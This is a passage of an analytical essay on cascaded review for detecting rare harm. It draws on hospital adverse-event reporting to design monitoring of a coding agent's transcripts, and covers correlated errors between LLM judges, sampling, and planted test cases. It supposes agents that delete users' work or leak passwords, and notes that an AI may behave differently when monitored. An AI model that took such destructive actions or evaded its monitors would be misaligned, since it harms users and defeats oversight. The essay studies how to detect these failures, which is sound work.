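The evidence about misses comes from the paid testers, not from a sample of unflagged traffic. They made about 198,000 attempts against the final system over some 1,700 hours and found one serious gap. Testers found 13 such gaps in 695,000 queries against the previous generation. If the two systems were equally secure and every query were an independent trial, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15 percent of the time. The queries were not independent, however, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The cost saving is therefore much better established than the security gain.

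OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote its description of the first stage as a "fast, topical classifier" that determines whether an exchange is about biology. Only exchanges on a dangerous topic go on to classification that takes more compute. Topic is an imprecise trigger, since most questions about biology are harmless. Anthropic's first stage looks more specifically for attempts to get around the model's safeguards, so it should forward fewer harmless questions, but judging what a user intends is harder than deciding whether a question is about biology.

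### Harm from AI tools in hospitals

Hospitals use AI to read scans, interpret patient monitor data and write notes, and it can injure patients, as other equipment can. Efforts to find such injuries have relied mainly on voluntary reports. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025) searched Pennsylvania's statewide reporting system for events in which AI had caused a problem or helped detect or prevent one.

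In most of the reports he examined, AI had helped. In several, software detected a significant finding that a person had missed on an image. Other reports concerned systems that predict when a patient at risk of falling is about to leave the bed. Often the software gave the alert, but staff could not reach the patient in time.

The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency where Taylor works, describes only a few cases in which AI caused or contributed to the event. In some, the AI misread an image or a monitoring device. In another, a new program overwhelmed staff with notifications, which reportedly delayed their recognition of an urgent finding. Too many alerts at the bedside can injure a patient, which is worse than the few minutes wasted by an unnecessary flag in a chart review.

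Becky Jones similarly says in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that her organisation had received few reports involving AI, and that those reports more often described AI as helping to identify an event.

These reports can't show that AI rarely harms patients, because a search finds an event only if staff report it and mention that AI was involved. If they report 5 percent of adverse events, within the range Sharek gives, and mention AI in half of the reports where it played a part, a search will find 2.5 percent of the adverse events to which AI contributed. The Patient Safety Authority notes that staff may not know that a device uses AI. When a clinician follows a wrong recommendation, the error may be discovered only much later, if at all.

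The reports are probably also biased in favour of AI. When software catches a finding that a radiologist missed, people notice the error because of the software, but when both miss it, there may be nothing to report until the patient returns with more advanced disease.

The Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "AI" in the report and name the product. In 2026, an American payment programme for clinicians goes further by including an activity that adds a field for AI-related events, including near misses, to a safety reporting system, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*. The definition covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so it includes much ordinary software too. A separate field makes reports easier to find, but it doesn't make staff more likely to notice or report an event.

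Chart review can find injuries that nobody reported, but reviewers can link them to AI only if the record shows that AI was used. If the notes don't mention that software analyzed a scan first, a reviewer can count a missed fracture as an adverse event without being able to connect it to the software.

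## Designing a staged review for an automated system

Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding agent destroys users' work, and it has a million transcripts to search. The company can sensibly make its decisions in the same order hospitals do, although some of the numbers change drastically when harm is rare.

### Define harm before choosing flags

The company could count every deletion the user did not ask for, count only those that made the user lose work, or also include commands that would have deleted files but failed. The choice can change the count substantially, as it did in the Canadian paediatric study.

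A team that chooses its flags first tends to define harm as whatever the flags detect. If it starts with delete commands, it will probably overlook an agent that overwrites a full file with an empty one. The definition of harm should specify whether omissions count, such as failing to make a backup the user requested, and whether one file lost over three sessions is one event or three.

A transcript rarely shows what the user values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for distortion. A company can measure risk in the same way, as long as it doesn't call the result a rate of harm.

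### Set the screen by what it could miss

Hospitals keep some weak triggers because of the kind of harm they detect. A company can apply the same reasoning by forwarding a transcript whenever the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss from missing that harm, exceeds the cost of a review.

If a review costs $1 and a missed harm costs $100, the screen should forward any transcript with more than a 1 percent chance of harm. If a missed harm costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent. If 0.01 percent of all transcripts involve harm, even an average transcript is worth reading, and the company may not want a screen at all.

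The rule assumes that finding the harm prevents the loss. A review after the fact can only prevent similar losses later, so the company should apply the rule to only the part of the cost it expects to avoid. It will also need different thresholds for different harms, since a lost draft is far less serious than a deleted customer database.

### Let the second stage judge the case

GTT physicians may anchor on the nurses' summary sheet, and a study of web pages shows how strong that effect can be. *WebOverlay* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that detects cookie notices and pop-ups covering a page. Annotators checked 2,364 pages with a model's label already filled in, and the researchers then had 289 of them labelled again without it.

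The two sets of labels differed on 12 pages, and on 11 of those the original annotator had agreed with the model. On long pages, the kappa between the model and the human labels was 0.88 when annotators could see the model's verdict and 0.59 when they couldn't. The blind labels also reversed the ranking of two models on these pages, with the cheaper model performing better than the one that had supplied the verdicts.

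The company should therefore give its second-stage reviewers the whole transcript and record their decision before it shows them the flag, at least for a random tenth of the transcripts. Reviewers should also record any harm they find beyond what was flagged. An agent flagged for deleting a file may have done nothing wrong by deleting it but published a password an hour later.

### One harmful transcript in 10,000

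Suppose 100 of the million transcripts contain harm. The screen and the second stage each have a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In the last row of the table, the second stage instead passes 10 percent of the screen's false alarms.

| | With harm | Without harm | Total | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the screen | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
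| Confirmed, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 181 | 45% |
| Confirmed, shared errors | 81 | 1,000 | 1,081 | 7.5% |

This screen is far more specific than the GTT, which would forward about 318,000 of the million transcripts at its average false-positive rate. Yet more than 99 percent of this screen's flags are false alarms. Even after a second stage with the same low error rate, more than half of the confirmed transcripts contain no harm.

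Human reviewers may do worse than the table assumes, because they would see only one harmful transcript in every 112. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. If the reviewers' miss rate also quadrupled, from 10 to 40 percent, they would confirm 54 of the 90 harmful transcripts they received. The rarity of harmful transcripts doesn't affect the miss rate of a model that judges each transcript separately.

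### When both stages make the same mistakes

The shared errors in the last row of the table need only be weakly correlated. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives formulas for two tests in series. In terms of the false-positive rates of the two stages, F₁ and F₂:

Overall false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂ + covariance

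The covariance measures how far the two stages tend to err on the same harmless transcripts. If their errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the overall false alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. In the last row the overall rate is 0.1 percent, so the covariance is 0.0009. This is a correlation of only about 0.09, but it produces ten times as many false alarms as independent errors would.

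Language models can share far more of their errors than that. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave models pairs of responses with known answers and asked which response was better. On one test set, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of about 8 percent, this means that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about six times in ten.

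If the two stages in the example had a correlation of 0.56, the second stage would confirm about 5,600 of the screen's false alarms, and only 1.4 percent of the confirmed transcripts would contain harm. The correlation could be quite different for transcripts, where most harmless cases are easy to judge.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. In the same test, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between strong models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, perhaps partly because the small models make many more errors, most of which a strong model avoids. A more independent group can also be less accurate. Voting together, 11 strong and small models were right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models.

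Adding more judges to a review helps less than finding judges that make different errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test.

Some cascades forward uncertain cases instead of suspicious ones. They accept the first stage's confident answers, whether positive or negative, a rule that *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls "believe the extreme". In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this rule on essays, chatbot replies and other texts, using two cheap classifiers as graders and language models as the second stage. On the cases where one classifier was most confidently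 wrong, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent.

As a result, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The cascades still saved money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. Some of the repeated errors may also reflect faulty human labels or different grading conventions rather than mistakes by the models.

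As in chart review, one benefit of shared errors is that the second stage recognises more of the harmful transcripts it receives. In the example, it could confirm up to 90 instead of 81. But *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence also makes the second test less sensitive among cases the first one missed, so the same model is a poor choice for checking the unflagged transcripts.

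Hospitals also have this problem, because nurses and physicians read the same chart, but their different training makes it milder. A company can measure the problem in its own system by having people identify several hundred of the screen's false alarms and counting how many the second stage also gets wrong. It can also give the second stage different evidence, such as the state of the user's files before and after the session.

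### Sampling the unflagged transcripts

In the example, the screen leaves 989,911 transcripts unflagged, ten of which contain harm. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including any of the ten. If it includes none, up to 0.3 percent of the unflagged transcripts, or about 2,960, could still contain harm. The screen's sensitivity could then be as low as 3 percent, so the company would learn almost nothing from the sample.

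To show with 95 percent confidence that the screen finds at least 80 percent of the harm, the company would need to review about 121,000 unflagged transcripts and find no harm in any of them. A sample that large would probably include at least one of the ten harmful ones, which would undermine the claim. A single false positive in a sample of 1,000 would also add 990 nonexistent misses to the estimate.

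Hospitals can sample more heavily where they expect missed events, such as among long stays. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a version of this, called stratified sampling, for finding rule-breaking comments that a platform has left up. A classifier's scores sort the comments into groups, and people judge a random sample from each group. A poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because people make the final decisions.

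Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contain eight of the ten misses. Reading all 10,000 would reveal those eight but double the second stage's workload. The other two are among 979,911 low-scoring transcripts, and a sample of 1,000 from that group will almost always include neither. About once in 490 attempts it will include one, and the estimated number of misses in the group will then be 980 instead of zero. The estimate from any single review is therefore useless, even though the estimates are correct on average.

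*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that sensitivity calculated from these counts isn't even correct on average, because it is a ratio of estimates. Stratified sampling can therefore find near misses and show that the threshold is too strict, but it can't rule out a kind of harm that the classifier scores low.

A quick second look at everything may find more than a careful look at a sample. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme's outcomes, describes this approach. Laboratory staff spent 60 seconds rechecking every slide that the first reader had called negative or inadequate, because this was as sensitive in preventing misses as rereading 10 percent of the negative slides at normal speed. In the transcript example, carefully reading a tenth of the transcripts would find one of the ten misses on average, while a quick search of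 all of them with a sensitivity of 30 percent would find three. With a 1 percent false-positive rate, the quick search would also add about 9,900 false alarms.

The recheck also misses cases, and ignoring those misses overestimates the screen's sensitivity. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) report in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* that most American laboratories calculated sensitivities well above 95 percent for Pap smears by rechecking negative slides, while large blinded studies found about 80 percent. In one trial, the recheck detected only 30 percent of missed slides at the mildest level of abnormality and none at higher levels.

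An analyst who knows the recheck's sensitivity can estimate total misses by dividing the number found by that sensitivity. For example, three misses found by a recheck with 30 percent sensitivity imply ten in all. Renshaw and colleagues estimated the recheck's sensitivity by having staff glance through 51,792 smears before the full reading instead of after it, so that the abnormal slides could serve as controls. Their laboratory's corrected sensitivity was 85 to 88 percent, and individual readers ranged from 64 to 100 percent.

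### Planting known cases

When real misses are too rare to sample, a company can insert transcripts with known harm and count how many the review finds. At least two Welsh laboratories tested their rapid recheck by adding slides they knew to be positive. Airports use a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately notifies the screener that it was a test.

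A hundred planted cases measure sensitivity far better than a random sample of the same size. If the two stages together find 90 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity is 82 to 95 percent, but it applies only to cases like the planted ones. If all 100 involve obvious delete commands, the company won't learn how well the review catches an agent that quietly corrupts a spreadsheet. The test also reveals failures anywhere in the process, including a broken connection between the screen and the reviewers.

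Planted cases can also make reviewers more alert, though only to similar targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search screens of rotated Ls for a T, which appeared in a tenth of the trials. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with a known T and showed its position afterwards. In a second experiment, participants looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at items resembling the planted target but didn't inspect more of the screen.

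Reviewers who often see planted deletions may get better at finding deletions without getting better at finding leaked passwords. Their score on the planted cases will then overstate their sensitivity to everything else. Planting cases also doesn't replace a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found it no more sensitive than double screening. The most useful planted cases are copies of real failures that someone discovered in some other way, with names and details changed. They must also be indistinguishable from ordinary transcripts, and the company has to remove them before it counts the harm.

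### Report PPV and sensitivity together

A company that reports only its 181 confirmed transcripts will nearly double the true amount of harm. With shared errors it will report 1,081, almost 11 times the true figure. In the earlier hospital example, false confirmations roughly offset the misses, but at this rarity they swamp them. The correction is to multiply the confirmed count by the final PPV and divide by the overall sensitivity:

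181 × 0.45 / 0.81 ≈ 100

The company can estimate the final PPV by having a separate panel judge a sample of the confirmed transcripts. Its estimate of sensitivity will be much less certain, so it should publish the confidence interval and say whether the estimate is based on planted or real cases. Either figure alone can mislead. For example, a stricter second stage could raise the PPV to 90 percent but miss many real cases by rejecting every doubtful one.

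Comparisons between two versions of a system need similar care if several models vote on each item. In one category of their test, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 response pairs, with ten votes on each pair. They found a significant difference in 79 percent of the panels when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52 percent when they counted each pair once. A company should therefore base its confidence intervals on the number of transcripts, not the number of votes.

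### Two cascades that saved little work

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (Hossen, Mistry and Kamal, 2026) describes a system for small garment factories that runs on a computer costing about $100. A small model flags images of knitted fabric that look unusual, and a larger model searches those for holes, oil spots and other defects. Of 249 test images, 20 showed a defect. The small model flagged all 20, along with 113 of the 229 defect-free images, so 85 percent of the images it passed to the larger model were false alarms.

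That percentage is a problem because the fabric screen forwards 53 percent of its material. The screen in the transcript example does worse on the same measure, but it forwards only 1 percent. Hossen and colleagues calculate that the fabric screen would still forward 50 percent of the images if only 1 percent of the fabric were defective. The perfect sensitivity is also doubtful, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same images they used to measure it. Even without that problem, a result of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 83 percent.

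The whole system processed images 36 percent faster than the large model alone, but 91 percent of the time saved came from loading one image while analysing another. The researchers estimate that the large model would have been faster than the cascade if it had also loaded images this way.

Huang and colleagues tried to put a lightweight screen in front of their overlay detector. The table shows the results for the better of two candidate screens.

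| Pages forwarded | Pages with an overlay kept |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

Every threshold that saved much work also discarded many real overlays, because the cheap model ranked pages poorly. The main detector cost only $63 per million pages, so the strictest threshold in the table would have saved at most $40 of that and lost two-fifths of the overlays. Huang and colleagues recommend running the main detector on every page when a missed overlay would corrupt later work.

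A cascade saves time only if screening every item takes less time than the second stage would have spent on the items filtered out. In the fabric system, the screen took 22.67 milliseconds per image, 53 percent of the large model's 42.47, but filtered out only 47 percent of the images. By these figures, the cascade took slightly longer than the large model would have alone. Hossen and colleagues report a 5 percent saving because the large model was slower, at 47.77 milliseconds per image, when they ran it by itself.

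A single stage is also better when there are few enough transcripts to read them all, or when the company can afford to run the second stage on every transcript and a miss would have severe consequences. People can't read a million transcripts, so they need a screen. A strong model might be able to, and the company should at least estimate what that would cost before it builds a cascade.

### Where the hospital comparison is weakest

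The most serious difference is that harm is much rarer in an automated system's transcripts than in hospital records. A hospital can learn from a sample of ten records every fortnight, but ten transcripts would be too few to be useful. The company can search groups of sessions where harm is more common, such as those where the agent had permission to delete files, but the results will not show how often harm occurs in other sessions. Rare harm can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to lead users to false beliefs.

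Software can log every message and command, so transcripts can be more complete than medical charts, which are selective. But a session's log may not show later consequences, such as a user discovering a month afterward that a file is missing. A company can partly fill this gap with complaints, requests to restore files and follow-up surveys.

An AI system may also behave differently when it is monitored, so a rate measured under known monitoring may not hold elsewhere.

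Retrospective review can't prevent irreversible actions. That delay is acceptable in the GTT, which measures harm over time, but an agent can erase a database in seconds. The company therefore needs a check that runs before such actions, and it can use the later review to measure how well that check works.

Pausing every flagged session would interrupt 10,089 users to stop 90 harmful sessions. The company could instead check only sessions in which the agent is about to do something permanent. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, including 50 of the 100 harmful sessions. The same screen would pause about 145 sessions, of which 45, or 31 percent, would be harmful. For the 50 harmful sessions it didn't check, the company would have to rely on backups, which make some otherwise permanent losses temporary.
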